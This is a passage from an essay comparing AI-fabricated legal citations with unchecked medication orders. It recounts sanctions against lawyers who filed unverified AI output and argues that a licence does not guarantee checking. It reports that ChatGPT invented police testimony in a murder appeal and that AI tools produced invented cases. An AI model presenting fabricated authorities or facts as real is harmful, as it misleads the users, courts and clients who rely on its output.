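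Even in citations, opposing counsel can miss errors. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion where two lawyers had misquoted authorities or cited ones that didn't support their point or came from the wrong jurisdiction. Opposing counsel had flagged only one of the eight. The judge ordered one of the lawyers to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

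An opposing lawyer who notices a missed argument has a reason to keep quiet about it. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* gained by exposing invented cases, but they would have gained nothing by pointing out a good argument the passenger's lawyers had overlooked. Medicine is better off in this respect, because a pharmacist who notices an overlooked drug interaction wants to correct the error.

False citations also harm fewer people than their publicity suggests. The clients in the Delaware case won despite the brief, and a judge who can't find a cited case will usually ignore it. The client in the New York trademark case fared worse, and the stakes can be much higher. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in 2026 after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A wrong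 dose of apixaban doesn't lead to a court ruling or news coverage, and if the patient bleeds, her doctors may attribute it to her age.

### What a licence guarantees

A licence should be a better safeguard in law than in medicine. Lawyers often have days to check a brief, while a physician may have minutes before the next patient. Lawyers also know that an opponent will read the brief and that a judge can name and fine them. Hundreds still filed material they hadn't verified, including a man who taught his colleagues how to use AI. A senator also criticized two judges for publishing faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

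Most lawyers who use AI may well check their citations, and the database would never record them. A licence still shows that a person was once able to do the check, and it gives a court or medical board someone to discipline for skipping it. But it can't show that the person did the check in a particular case, which the developer of an assistant assumes when it treats a user's credentials as a safeguard against mistakes.

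Courts catch false citations because someone other than the author receives the claim with its source. A pharmacist usually receives an order for apixaban 5 mg twice a day without the reasoning behind it. If the order included the woman's age, weight and creatinine and the label's dosing rule, the pharmacist could find the mistake about as quickly as the airline's lawyers could look up a case.
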